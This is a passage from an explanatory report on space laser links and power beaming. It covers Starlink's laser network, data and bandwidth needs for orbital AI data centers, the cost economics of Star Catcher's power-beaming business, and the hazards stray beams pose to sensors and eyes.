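Starlink, SpaceX's existing laser network, passes internet traffic between satellites until it reaches one that can send it to the ground by radio. SpaceX plans to connect its orbital data centers to the same network, so they would depend on laser data links even if they never used a power beam.

### From one satellite to the next

A laser terminal is a small swiveling telescope with a laser and a light sensor behind it. To connect two satellites, control software gives each terminal the other's predicted position, and each telescope turns toward it.

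This first aim is usually too rough. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's research paper on Project Suncatcher, gives the example of a 10-centimeter telescope that sends infrared light over 5,000 kilometers. The light would cover a spot about 190 meters wide, but a satellite that can hold its direction to within 175 microradians might miss by almost 900 meters.

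One terminal therefore sweeps its beam across the area where the other could be, which is about 85 times the area of the beam's spot. At a hundredth of a second per position, the sweep takes about a second. When the beam crosses the other satellite, a sensor there detects the light's direction, and that satellite's terminal sends a beam back. Each terminal then uses the incoming light to stay on target, with a fast-moving mirror that cancels out the satellite's vibrations.

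The simplest way to put data on the beam is to switch the light on for a one and off for a zero. At 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) per second, each bit takes up 3 millimeters of the beam, so a 5,000-kilometer link carries about 1.7 billion bits at any moment. Faster systems also shift the timing of the light's waves and send two signals at once, in waves that vibrate at right angles to each other.

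Very little of the light reaches the other telescope. In Google's example of a 5,000-kilometer link, the laser emits 5 watts and at best 1.6 microwatts (millionths of a watt) arrive, or about one part in three million. That is around 12 trillion photons per second, or 125 per bit at 100 gigabits per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that simple on-off signals need about 71 photons per bit, while a more complex method that fits more data into each color needs about 196. The link can therefore carry roughly 100 gigabits per second, but nowhere near ten times as much.

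The data travels in small packets that each carry a destination address. A computer on the receiving satellite reads the address and sends the packet on by laser to another satellite, or down to a ground station. Most links to the ground use radio, because clouds block laser light.

A route through space can be faster than one on the ground. Light covers 10,000 kilometers of vacuum in 33 milliseconds but takes about 49 in glass fiber. The trip up to a satellite 550 kilometers high and back down adds only about 4 milliseconds, plus the time the satellites take to forward the packets.

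### Starlink's laser network

By the end of 2025, SpaceX had more than 9,000 active Starlink satellites and more than 24,000 lasers in orbit, according to Starlink's *Progress 2025*. Each V2 Mini, the model SpaceX was launching that year, has three lasers.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say a Starlink laser carries about 100 gigabits per second over distances of up to 5,400 kilometers, which is roughly the distance at which Earth blocks the view between two satellites at an altitude of 550 kilometers. New Space Economy gives a top speed of 200 gigabits per second for the V2 Mini. Both figures could be right, since more light arrives over shorter distances and allows a faster link.

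Every link needs a laser at each end, so 24,000 lasers can form at most 12,000 links. At 100 gigabits per second each, those links would carry a total of 1.2 petabits (million billion bits) per second in each direction. This fits SpaceX's description of its network as having "petabit" capacity, although a packet that crosses five links uses capacity on all five.

Individual links do fail. *Achieving ⪆99% link uptime on a fleet of 100G space laser inter-satellite* (2024), a conference talk about SpaceX's network, reported that links were working more than 99 percent of the time. A link that worked exactly 99 percent of the time would be down for about 14 minutes a day. Customers rarely notice, because the network can send their data by another route. During the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Starlink used its lasers to move traffic to ground stations elsewhere in Europe. Starlink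 says that better vibration control and faster rerouting in 2025 cut the number of lost test messages on laser routes by a factor of two to three.

SpaceX has begun launching a faster satellite model, V3. Each V3 satellite has six lasers that SpaceX rates at 400 gigabits per second, according to Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026). The first V3 satellites to reach orbit flew on SpaceX's Starship rocket on September 28, 2026, three days before Protostar's launch, according to Wall's *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026). The 400-gigabit rate is a design figure, so for now the older lasers are better evidence of what works in orbit.

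Other spacecraft can use the network too. A Starlink laser connected a crewed Dragon capsule to it during the Fram2 mission in April 2025. That summer, SpaceX flew two Mini Lasers, terminals it sells to other satellite operators. The two terminals exchanged data with Starlink satellites at more than 25 gigabits per second. Starcloud has ordered Starlink lasers for its orbital data centers.

### How a data link differs from a power beam

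The next table compares Google's example of a long data link with a power beam that gives a customer 1 kilowatt of electricity. It assumes the customer's panel converts half of the laser light.

| | Laser data link | Power beam |
|---|---|---|
| Light sent | About 5 watts | At least 2,000 watts |
| Light needed at the receiver | 1 to 2 microwatts | About 2,000 watts |
| Useful width of the spot | 190 meters, for a 10-centimeter telescope | A few meters, about the width of the panel |
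| Cost of a break of a hundredth of a second | About 1 gigabit of data to send again | 10 joules, which almost any battery can supply |
| Cost of a break of half an hour | Little, if the data can take another route | 500 watt-hours from a battery |

If a data link's spot doubles in width, the receiving telescope collects a quarter as much light and the link has to slow down. A slower link can still be useful, but a satellite that receives only a quarter of the power it needs may have to shut down.

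If each of Starlink's 24,000 lasers delivered as much light to solar cells as the laser in Google's example, and the cells converted half of it to electricity, they would produce about 0.02 watts in total. Star Catcher therefore couldn't turn Starlink into a power grid by changing the satellites' software.

Star Catcher's nodes would need to aim with one-microradian accuracy. That is well within what commercial data terminals have demonstrated, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. But each of those terminals can follow the laser its partner shines back, whereas Star Catcher's customers won't carry a beacon.

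### Connecting computing satellites to Starlink

According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), lasers would link SpaceX's million proposed computing satellites to one another and to the first two generations of Starlink satellites, which would pass the data to ground stations. The application predates AI1, but AI1 is SpaceX's first design for such a satellite and would presumably connect in the same way.

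In its March filing, SpaceX says that the computing satellites would rely "almost entirely" on laser links, with a small band of radio frequencies as a backup for controlling them. In another filing, it says that normally none of the satellites should be transmitting by radio. If all of a satellite's lasers failed, SpaceX could still steer it by radio, but would probably have to stop selling its computing.

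With this arrangement, SpaceX doesn't have to build a second network of ground stations, but the data centers would share Starlink's capacity with millions of internet customers. That could become a problem, depending on what the computing satellites do.

### Answering requests needs little data

A satellite that answers users' questions can work almost independently of other satellites because it sends little data. Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long. If a satellite with a full rack of AI chips wrote a million tokens per second, which would be a very good rate, its output would be about 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, per second. The Mini Laser has carried data at almost 800 times that rate.

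A million such satellites would together send 32 terabits (trillion bits) per second. If each reply crossed five laser links on average, the replies would use 160 terabits per second of the network's capacity, around an eighth of the 1.2 petabits estimated above. Pictures and video need far more data than text, but one satellite's Mini Laser could still carry 1,000 high-quality video streams at 10 megabits per second each.

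Google's prototype has already answered requests without a partner. In late October, it ran Google's Gemma 4 model and returned a haiku. *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls this the first AI response from one of Google's data center chips in orbit. *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google sent the prompt as the satellite passed over a ground station, and the poem came back as it flew over Svalbard, Norway. The satellite can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes.

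This is good evidence that a satellite can run a model by itself, though at a tiny scale. A commercial service couldn't make its users wait until a satellite was above a ground station. A laser link to Starlink would remove that wait, and it wouldn't have to be fast.

Answering a single question with a larger model may take dozens of chips, which have to exchange data very quickly. Designers can avoid laser links between these chips by putting them all on one satellite, as SpaceX plans to do with AI1. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a single long satellite with copper connections that carry 800 gigabits per second between neighboring parts half a meter apart. Copper connections are simpler than lasers because they don't have to be aimed, but they only work if the model fits on one satellite.

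### Training needs much faster links

Training a large model is harder to spread across satellites because the chips have to keep sharing their results. In a common method, each satellite runs its own copy of the model on different examples. It calculates a small correction to each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The satellites then average their corrections before the next step.

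Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each correction takes up two bytes. A full set of corrections is then 1.6 terabits, and a standard way of averaging them requires each satellite to send about twice that amount. The table shows how long this would take if the chips calculate for 5 seconds in each step and pause while they exchange data.

| Speed of the link | Where the speed comes from | Time to exchange data | Share of time the chips are idle |
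|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | Starlink's Mini Laser, in orbit | 128 seconds | 96% |
| 100 gigabits per second | Ordinary Starlink lasers, in orbit | 32 seconds | 86% |
| 400 gigabits per second | Starlink V3, design figure | 8 seconds | 62% |
| 800 gigabits per second | Google's bench test, on the ground | 4 seconds | 44% |
| 10 terabits per second | Google's target | 0.3 seconds | 6% |

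Engineers can hide some of this delay by sending the first corrections while the chips are still calculating the rest. This helps a lot if the exchange takes 4 seconds, but not if it takes 32. In Google's data centers on the ground, each chip has a connection of several hundred gigabits per second, so a few dozen chips together use around 10 terabits per second.

Reliability also matters more. Connecting 81 satellites into one group takes at least 80 links. If each link works 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all 80 work at once only about 45 percent of the time. One broken link could stop every chip in a training cluster, so the cluster would need spare routes or much more reliable links.

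Shared results can also spread errors. Radiation sometimes changes a bit in a chip without warning. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google estimate from proton-beam tests that this would spoil about one answer in 3 million if a chip in orbit gives one answer per second. At the same error rate, 10,000 chips would produce a silent error roughly every six minutes. An error in an answer usually affects one user, but an error in training could pass into every copy of the model. The team considers the rate probably acceptable for answering requests and says that its effect on training needs more study.

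Satellites can train a model over slower links if each one takes many steps alone and shares its results only occasionally. In the example above, averaging once every 100 steps over an ordinary 100-gigabit link would leave the chips idle only 6 percent of the time, the same as averaging after every step at 10 terabits per second. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the training may need more steps or produce a slightly worse model. If researchers can keep these drawbacks small, satellites will have less need for very fast links.

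*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes dividing the work between ordinary constellations, which would do some computing close to users, and satellites in tight formation in dawn-dusk orbits, which would serve as data centers. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) points out that software for such systems would have to take account of each satellite's physical condition and position. Programs on the ground can usually rely on the cables between computers staying in place.

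### Why Google wants satellites to fly close together

Google's proposed solution is to make the links very short. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want each link to carry about 10 terabits per second, a hundred times the speed of an ordinary Starlink laser. They would use the kind of equipment found in data centers on the ground, which sends many slightly different colors of infrared light along the same path, each with its own data. With 24 colors at 400 gigabits per second each, one beam would carry 9.6 terabits per second.

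Such equipment needs much more light at the receiver. Each color requires about 10 microwatts, so 24 colors require 240 microwatts. The long link in Google's example delivers 1.6 microwatts, 1/150 of that. A more powerful laser could make up some of the difference, but moving the satellites closer is easier. Because received power falls with the square of the distance, shortening the link by a factor of about 12, from 5,000 kilometers to roughly 400, increases the power 150 times. Google's team puts the limit for 24 colors at about 300 kilometers with the same 10-centimeter telescope.

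Received power therefore explains why the satellites should be within a few hundred kilometers of each other. It doesn't explain why Google's example cluster is only 2 kilometers across. The reason for the tighter spacing is that over very short distances a beam hardly spreads, so several can run side by side without mixing. The longest distance at which a beam stays about as narrow as the telescope is roughly

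distance = π × (beam radius)² ÷ wavelength

At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometers, a laser beam 10 centimeters wide can span a link of about 5 kilometers. A beam half as wide can span only 1.25 kilometers, but four of them fit in the square opening that would hold one 10-centimeter beam. For a link of 320 meters, the beams can be narrow enough for 16 to fit. If each carried 9.6 terabits per second, together they would carry about 150 terabits per second.

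In a lab test, Google's team used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits per second in each direction through a short stretch of open air. That is about a twelfth of the speed planned for one beam. The result shows that the data center equipment can work without a fiber between its two ends. The team did not test whether the equipment could find a moving satellite or survive a launch, and less light would reach the receiver over the longer distances in a real cluster.

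### Flying 81 satellites in a cluster

The 81 satellites in Google's example cluster would fly at an average altitude of 650 kilometers, and the distance between neighbors would vary from about 100 to 200 meters.

Satellites can't simply be parked in a grid, because one that is 100 meters higher than its neighbor takes slightly longer to circle Earth and falls behind by almost a kilometer on every orbit. In Google's design, each of the 81 satellites follows a slightly different oval orbit, chosen so that all of them take exactly the same time to go around. Seen from the middle of the cluster, the other satellites appear to move around it in ovals twice as long as high. The cluster changes shape twice per orbit and then returns to its starting arrangement, using no fuel in the ideal case.

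Satellites drift from their ideal orbits mainly because Earth bulges at the equator. Google's team calculates that a small change in the shape of the cluster would limit this drift to less than 3 meters per second per year for a satellite 1 kilometer from the center. Over five years, the satellite's thrusters would have to correct a modest 15 meters per second or so. Air drag and other disturbances would add to that.

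The larger risk is probably that a satellite stops responding and nobody can steer it as it moves among neighbors 100 meters away. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that the satellites could also swing from side to side, partly for safety, but their simple simulation doesn't test how a failure would affect a cluster. They also acknowledge that no group of satellites has flown so close together on this scale.

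Satellites in SpaceX's sun-synchronous rings would be much farther apart than those in Google's cluster, but their 4-kilometer spacing is still close enough for a 10-terabit link by Google's calculations. A row of 81 satellites would stretch over 320 kilometers, and light would take about a millisecond to cross it, compared with less than a hundredth of a millisecond for Google's cluster. That delay doesn't matter to someone waiting for an answer, but it could slow down training, especially if data has to pass through dozens of satellites. SpaceX doesn't appear to have published the speed of the links between its computing satellites.

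Rojas and Stanciuc both report that Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 to test laser communication between them. The test should show whether the bench equipment can find and hold a moving target, and how fast the link runs in orbit. With only two satellites, Google won't be able to test routing around a broken link or keeping a whole cluster in formation.

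## Who would buy power in orbit, and at what cost?

Star Catcher has signed seven agreements to sell power from satellites that it hasn't built yet. Its service would make most sense for satellite owners who need a lot of extra power for a day or more, but only rarely, and for owners whose solar panels have failed. For most others, carrying more solar panels or a bigger battery would be cheaper, based on the rough cost estimates below.

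### Investors and customers

Star Catcher has announced two rounds of investment, $12.25 million in July 2024 and $65 million in May 2026, which add up to about $77 million. The company gives its total as $88 million, so it apparently raised about $11 million more with less publicity.

In its May announcement, Star Catcher (2026) reported seven power purchase agreements, several government contracts and a "qualified commercial pipeline" (its own list of possible sales) worth more than $3 billion a year. SpaceNews' *Star Catcher raises $65 million for space power grid* puts the signed business at $60 million in total, or 2 percent of what the pipeline would bring in each year.

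Two of the buyers are well documented: Astro Digital, which signed with Star Catcher in September 2025, and Loft Orbital, which signed in November. Both run satellites that carry other people's equipment, so spare power would give them more to sell. But both have worked with Star Catcher on its tests. Astro Digital's solar panel was a target at Kennedy, and Loft's satellites ran the tracking software. Their agreements are therefore weaker evidence of demand than agreements with companies that had no other reason to sign.

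The other named deals sound looser. Ahmad describes partnerships with Starcloud, with the orbital computing company Satlyt, and with Mission Space, which monitors space weather and would supply Star Catcher with data. In August 2026, Star Catcher added Aethero, which makes computers for satellites. Benchmark.pl's *Star Catcher i Aethero łączą siły* (2026) describes that deal as cooperation to supply satellites with extra energy. It isn't clear which of these deals are among the seven.

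Star Catcher also collects letters of intent, which usually record a customer's interest without obliging it to buy anything. It had about half a dozen in July 2024, according to Via Satellite (2024), and Ahmad counted more than 30 by October 2025.

### What a buyer has agreed to

A power purchase agreement is a contract to buy electricity, often from a plant that doesn't exist yet. Solar and wind developers use these agreements to borrow money, because banks lend more readily against promised income. The contract sets a price, an amount and a date by which deliveries must start. The buyer typically pays nothing until the plant delivers, and can usually leave if the developer misses the date by too much. Some contracts also make the buyer pay for a minimum amount whether it uses the power or not.

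Star Catcher doesn't appear to have published the terms of any of its agreements. If the terms are typical, Astro Digital and Loft risk very little by signing. They would get a place in line for a service that might be useful, and would owe nothing if Star Catcher never launched a node. A large deposit or a minimum payment would be much stronger evidence that they expect to use the service.

The value of the agreements is also uncertain. New Space Economy reported that Star Catcher had six by November 2025, which the company valued together at tens of millions of dollars a year through the end of the decade. The $60 million that SpaceNews reported six months later covered all of the company's signed contracts. Both figures can be right if customers pay about $20 million a year for three years, starting around 2028.

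In September 2026, Virtus Solis, an American startup, agreed to sell 100 megawatts of power from orbit to Brae Systems, a data center company, for use on the ground over 20 years. Power Online's *Virtus Solis Signs Landmark 20-Year Space Solar PPA With Brae Systems* says the agreement is worth several billion dollars. The companies signed six months before Virtus Solis's first public demonstration, which is planned for March 2027.

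POWER Magazine's *How to Underwrite an Orbital Solar PPA* (2026) describes Virtus Solis's power purchase agreement as the first of its kind, but Star Catcher made its deal with Astro Digital a year earlier. Virtus Solis can claim only the first agreement for power sent to Earth.

### Money from the Space Force

Star Catcher's government contracts have so far been small. The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded the first in January 2025, worth up to $74,795, according to HigherGov's contract record *FA864925P0040*. A second followed in December 2025, worth $1.25 million, according to Washington Technology's *Star Catcher closes $65M Series A round for space grid strategy* (2026).

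Star Catcher may receive a much larger award. On August 20, 2026, the US Space Force chose it and ten other companies for STRATFI, a program that helps small firms turn a prototype into something the military can use. Space Systems Command's *SpaceWERX Selects 11 Companies to Power the Next Generation of Space Capabilities* (2026) puts the total for all eleven at $562.5 million, an average of about $51 million each, but gives no figure for Star Catcher. Private investors supply $245 million of the total. Payload's *SpaceWERX Announces 2026 STRATFI Awardees* (2026) calls the awards "just the starting line", and the companies still had to agree on contract terms.

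The $60 million that SpaceNews reported for Star Catcher is for signed power deliveries, and it predates the STRATFI selection by three months. Neither the company's May announcement nor the Space Force's August one mentions a $60 million Space Force contract. Scout Space, another company in the same STRATFI group, confirmed a $60 million award, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Scout Space's $60M Award Exposes the Space Domain Awareness Order-Book Problem* (2026). Star Catcher's award could be of a similar size, though part of it would be private money.

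The Space Force is also paying a competitor. SatNews' *Pulse Space Secures $40 Million U.S. Space Force Contract* (2026) reports a July award for laser power beaming.

### From one test satellite to 200 nodes

Star Catcher plans to launch its next satellite, DemoSat-2, about a year after the first test in orbit. Ahmad says it should transmit several kilowatts. The first commercial nodes would come next, at around 100 kilowatts each. The company hopes to have a working grid by the end of the decade. The full fleet would have 200 nodes.

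That schedule is very tight. If the first node launched in January 2028, Star Catcher would have to launch five or six nodes a month to complete the fleet by the end of 2030. The company had about 40 employees in May 2026. A "working grid" in 2030 seems more likely to mean a handful of nodes than the full fleet.

Power from a handful of nodes would be hard to sell. A node at 1,500 kilometers that can reach customers 2,000 kilometers away covers about 1.4 percent of the space in which satellites at 550 kilometers fly. With ten nodes, a customer could get power at most 14 percent of the time, in short stretches as a node passed. With 200 evenly spread nodes, a customer would have nearly three in reach on average. Early customers would have to accept poor coverage or wait for more nodes, but Ahmad reports that Star Catcher plans to pay for later nodes with revenue from the first ones.

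### Ten kilowatts from panels or from a node

Star Catcher hasn't published a price for its power or the cost of a node. The comparison below is for a satellite that needs an extra 10 kilowatts, and nearly every figure in it is an assumption.

| Item | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Customer's solar array | $300 per watt, and 10 kilograms per kilowatt |
| Customer's battery | $20,000 and 6.7 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, with a third of the capacity used each time |
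| Launch | $7,000 per kilogram, which is SpaceX's rideshare price of $350,000 for 50 kilograms |
| Node's solar array | 200 kilowatts at $100 per watt, because lenses reduce the number of cells |
| Node's lasers, telescopes, radiators and other equipment | $20 million |
| Node's mass | 4 metric tons |
| Node's output | 100 kilowatts of light, which customers turn into 45 kilowatts of electricity |
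| Working life | Five years for both satellites |

An extra 10 kilowatts of solar panels costs $3 million and weighs 100 kilograms, which adds $0.7 million in launch costs, for a total of $3.7 million. To keep supplying that power through a 36-minute eclipse, the satellite also needs 60 percent more panels and an 18 kilowatt-hour battery, which brings the total to about $7.1 million.

The node costs $20 million for the array, $20 million for the other equipment and $28 million for launch, or $68 million altogether. This leaves out staff, spare nodes and profit, and it assumes that the node is never in Earth's shadow, so it flatters the laser. Each customer has to cover its share of the node:

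cost per customer = node cost × (power wanted ÷ power the node can deliver) × share of time

If a customer constantly draws 10 of the node's 45 kilowatts, its share of the node's cost is $15.1 million. The customer's own panels and battery would cost less than half as much. The node only becomes competitive when customers take turns drawing power.

| Share of time the customer draws 10 kilowatts | Customers per node | Cost per customer | Cost per customer if only a third of the light hits the panel |
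|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | $15.1 million | $40.8 million |
| 50% | 9 | $7.6 million | $20.4 million |
| 25% | 18 | $3.8 million | $10.2 million |
| 10% | 45 | $1.5 million | $4.1 million |
| 5% | 90 | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |

(The customer numbers are for the efficient case. If only a third of the light hits the panel, a node can serve little more than a third as many.)

The laser is cheaper than $3.7 million of panels for anyone who needs the power less than about 24 percent of the time. If two thirds of the light misses the panel, as it could with a small satellite at 1,000 kilometers, the limit drops to 9 percent.

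### When the customer needs it

The pattern of use matters as much as the total. A radar satellite might need 10 kilowatts for about ten minutes of every orbit, or 10 percent of the time. A 4.8 kilowatt-hour battery and 1.6 kilowatts of panels to recharge it would meet that need for around $0.9 million including launch, compared with $1.5 million for the laser. Both costs rise in proportion to the minutes of use, so on these assumptions the battery is cheaper for any short, regular burst.

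Buying laser power would also cost more than adding onboard equipment to cover eclipses. A satellite that already has 10 kilowatts of panels could add the battery and extra panels it needs for the dark part of each orbit for $3.4 million, while its share of a node for the same 36 minutes would cost $5.7 million.

Now suppose another satellite needs 10 kilowatts around the clock, but only one day in ten. A battery that could power it for the whole day would weigh about 4.8 metric tons, so the satellite would instead need the full $7.1 million of panels and battery, which would sit mostly idle. A share of the node would still cost $1.5 million. This is the best case for Star Catcher. It could fit a satellite that watches floods or wars, or one that occasionally processes a large backlog of images, provided its radiators can handle the extra heat.

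Sharing also works less well if customers all want power at the same time. A node with 45 customers, each drawing 10 kilowatts for a tenth of the time, would be fully used on average, but it can serve only four at full power at once. If they drew power at random, five or more would want it nearly half the time. With 20 customers, this would happen only about 4 percent of the time, but each would have to pay $3.4 million, almost as much as for panels. Customers who can book a day in advance avoid most of this problem, and neighboring nodes could take some of the overflow.

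A full fleet of 200 nodes, each serving 20 such customers, would need 4,000 customers. The fleet would cost $13.6 billion, about 150 times what Star Catcher has raised. Replacing the nodes every five years would cost $2.7 billion a year, so on these figures the company would need to turn nearly all of its $3 billion pipeline into sales just to pay for its hardware.

If a node cost half as much, or lasted ten years instead of five, the laser would beat panels for customers who need power up to about half of the time, and batteries would lose their advantage for short bursts. The assumed cost of the node is the least certain figure in the comparison, since nobody has built one.

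### Bigger satellites and cheaper rockets

Customers can also buy a satellite that generates more power itself. K2 Space, an American startup, builds large satellites with large solar arrays and is growing quickly, according to Holmes (2026) in *K2 Space CEO Sets Out Expansive Growth Plan as High-Power Demand Increases*. The company has advertised its Mega satellite, with 20 kilowatts of power, for about $15 million. In the example above, a customer would pay roughly the same amount for a full-time share of 10 kilowatts from a node, and K2's price includes the rest of the satellite.

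The Space Force has backed both approaches. It chose K2's Mega for STRATFI two years before it chose Star Catcher (U.S. Space Force, *SpaceWERX announces Program Year 24.2 STRATFI selections at Fed Supernova*). But a satellite that large takes up much more of a rocket than a small one, and an owner with a dozen small satellites already in orbit can't swap them for large ones.

Star Catcher's agreement with Astro Digital could let Astro Digital keep its satellites small. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Astro Digital Signs Power Purchase Agreement with Star Catcher* reports that customers would get five to ten times the power of their onboard systems, and New Space Economy reports that platforms of about 1 kilowatt could support missions that need more than 10 kilowatts. This would save the mass of a large array, but by the earlier estimate, a panel at ten times its normal output would reach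 about 174 °C in eclipse. Astro Digital may therefore have to buy tougher panels, which would offset some of the savings.

Cheaper launches would reduce the cost of both choices. SpaceX designed Starship for reuse, and in November 2026 it caught the returning vehicle after an orbital flight for the first time (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). If Starship lowered the launch price to $500 per kilogram, which is an assumption and not a price SpaceX offers, 10 kilowatts of panels would cost $3.05 million instead of $3.7 million. The node's cost would fall by a larger percentage, from $68 million to $42 million, because launch makes up more of it. The laser would then be cheaper than panels for customers who need power up to a third of the time.

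With these numbers, cheap launch alone would slightly help Star Catcher. But it would also let designers use heavier, much cheaper solar panels. Suppose mass-produced silicon arrays cost $30 per watt and weigh twice as much as the arrays in the example. Ten kilowatts would then cost only $0.4 million in orbit. A node built with the same panels would cost about $29 million, of which $20 million would still go to lasers and other equipment. Laser power would be worth buying only for customers who need power less than about 6 percent of the time.

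Cheaper panels are therefore a bigger threat to Star Catcher than cheaper rockets. SpaceX's planned panel factory in Texas could lower panel prices if the company sells to others. Even if it doesn't, competing manufacturers may also start using silicon.

### Star Catcher's answer

Rush answers doubts about cost by saying that Star Catcher's service "will lower the initial capital outlay for everybody" (Payload, *Star Catcher Closes $12.25M Seed Round*, 2024). An operator that needs 20 kilowatts could buy a tenth of the usual panels and pay Star Catcher for the remaining power as it used it. In its release on the Loft Orbital deal, published by Business Wire, the company also promises lower upfront costs.

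This is a reasonable argument for a startup, which may spend money on panels two years before its satellite earns anything. If its investors expect a return of 20 percent a year, $3.7 million of panels effectively costs it $5.3 million by the time the satellite is working. In the first comparison, that would raise the limit for the laser from 24 to 35 percent of the time. But Star Catcher also has to pay for its nodes before they earn anything, and its investors will expect a similar return. Pay-as-you-go pricing moves much of the risk from the customer to Star Catcher, which then has to charge for it.

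Rush also expects every spacecraft to need the service eventually, and told SpaceNews that some would use it to "extend the life of the spacecraft or recover". Recovery is probably the most persuasive example, because an owner can't add panels to a satellite already in orbit. A 1,500-watt satellite loses 750 watts if one of its two solar wings fails to open. The remaining wing, with perhaps 2 square meters of panel, would catch only about a fifth of a node's light at 1,000 kilometers. The owner's share of the node would cost around $5 million over five years, which is expensive for 750 watts but worth paying to save a $20 million satellite. Such failures are rare, though, and revenue from them could hardly pay for a fleet.

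### Selling power to the ground

Some companies want to sell beamed power to customers on Earth, where other electricity is much cheaper. Power from the node in the first comparison would have to sell for about $35 per kilowatt-hour to recover the node's cost over five years, even if it ran constantly. A satellite owner might accept that, since electricity from its own extra panels costs around $14 per kilowatt-hour over the same period. Factories and data centers on the ground typically pay well under 20 cents. If Virtus Solis' contract is worth $3 billion, the price is about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

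Cowboy Space, whose first satellite, Reason-1, launched on the same rocket as Protostar, also aims to send power to the ground. A satellite in low orbit stays above one place for only about ten minutes per pass. Delivering 1 kilowatt throughout each pass would give the customer less than 0.2 kilowatt-hours, worth a few cents at ordinary prices. Continuous service would require a large fleet, and clouds could still interrupt a laser beam.

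Armed forces are a more plausible first market, because they already pay far more than the normal price for power in remote places. A fuel convoy needs trucks, drivers and guards, and an enemy can attack it. Jewett's *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program* (2026) reports that the program selected Katalyst Space in September 2026 to demonstrate beaming power from space to remote locations. Katalyst's power would have to compete with diesel delivered to a remote base, so it could cost much more than electricity in a city and still be competitive.

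## What hazards and rules come with power lasers in orbit?

A power beam that misses its target is most dangerous to cameras, because a lens can focus even a weak laser onto a tiny spot. Heating is a smaller problem unless the beam stays on the wrong surface for minutes. In the United States, no agency is clearly responsible for approving the beam itself. The FCC licenses a satellite's radio and reviews its plans for avoiding debris. The military's Laser Clearinghouse checks laser firings against satellite paths, but a private company doesn't automatically have to use it.

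### What a stray beam could do

A laser hundreds of kilometers away is practically a point, so a telescope can focus its light onto a spot a fiftieth of a millimeter wide. The Sun's image covers a fairly large part of the sensor because the Sun is half a degree wide in the sky.

The table assumes a telescope with a 10-centimeter aperture and a 1-meter focal length. The table also includes a star tracker, a small camera that a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing. The star tracker's 2-centimeter lens blurs each star to a twentieth of a millimeter.

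| What the sensor is looking at | Light entering the lens | Intensity on the sensor, per square centimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope: the Sun | 11 watts | 16 watts |
| Star tracker: a laser at two suns | 0.9 watts | 40,000 watts |
| Telescope: the example Protostar laser, 100 km away | 0.9 watts | 200,000 watts |
| Telescope: a laser at two suns | 21 watts | 5 million watts |

In laboratory tests, continuous lasers began to damage silicon camera chips at intensities from thousands to around a million watts per square centimeter, depending on the color and the length of exposure. All three example lasers could therefore cause permanent damage. A spot this small heats up in far less than a thousandth of a second, so a brief hit might be enough.

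Dazzling a sensor takes much less light. A star tracker can detect stars that deliver about a ten-billionth of a watt per square meter, so faint light from the edge of a power beam could hide them. The satellite can then usually rely on gyroscopes for a while, but its pointing gradually gets worse.

The danger is limited because a sensor has to be pointing toward the laser to be harmed. Star Catcher's nodes would fly above most of their customers, so Earth observation cameras, which point down, would usually face away from the lasers. Star trackers and astronomical telescopes point outward and are more exposed. But a star tracker with a view 20 degrees wide covers less than 1 percent of the sky, so most satellites that crossed a beam would be unharmed.

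Chance crossings would also be fairly rare. With 11,000 satellites below the node, about as many as SpaceX has now, one would pass through a 7-meter beam roughly once every four days of continuous operation. If SpaceX launched all one million of its authorized computing satellites and they flew below the node, there would be a crossing about once an hour. Each crossing would last a couple of milliseconds, too short to heat anything much larger than a spot on a sensor.

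The customer is at more risk because it stays in the beam for minutes. A 7-meter spot covers the whole body of a small satellite as well as its panels. A black surface with insulation behind it would reach about 195 °C at two suns and 427 °C at ten. At ten suns, a silvered radiator that absorbs a tenth of the light would still take in about 1,360 watts per square meter, more than three times the roughly 410 that one radiator face emits at 27 °C. Star Catcher says its customers' satellites need no modifications, but some would probably have to keep their star trackers turned away from the node.

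Light that misses the customer can also reach the ground. When a node at 1,500 kilometers aims at a customer within range at 550 kilometers, its beam nearly always points toward Earth. The 21-kilowatt beam from the earlier small-satellite example would make a spot about 10 meters wide directly below the node. In clear air, the brightest part would reach around 900 watts per square meter, which is less than sunlight, but the eye focuses laser light much more tightly. The usual safety limit for a long look at this color is about 20 watts per square meter. The spot would sweep past a person in one or two milliseconds, but it could still exceed the limit for such a short flash, which is nearly 200 watts per square meter.

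Binoculars or a telescope would collect more of the light than the naked eye. Astronomers have raised a similar concern about Reflect Orbital, an American startup that wants to use mirrors in orbit to light places on the ground. According to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*, the company acknowledges in its filings that its test satellite could permanently damage the eyes of someone looking through a mid-sized telescope.

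### How companies plan to keep beams safe

A company can make its beam too weak to harm anything that enters it. Overview Energy says the near-infrared light it plans to send to Earth will be safe for people, animals, aircraft and spacecraft. Arena Magazine's *Making Space Lasers Boring* contrasts this with active safety, in which a system detects an object in the beam's path and switches the beam off. Star Catcher needs active safety because a beam strong enough to be useful to a customer far exceeds the safe limit for eyes.

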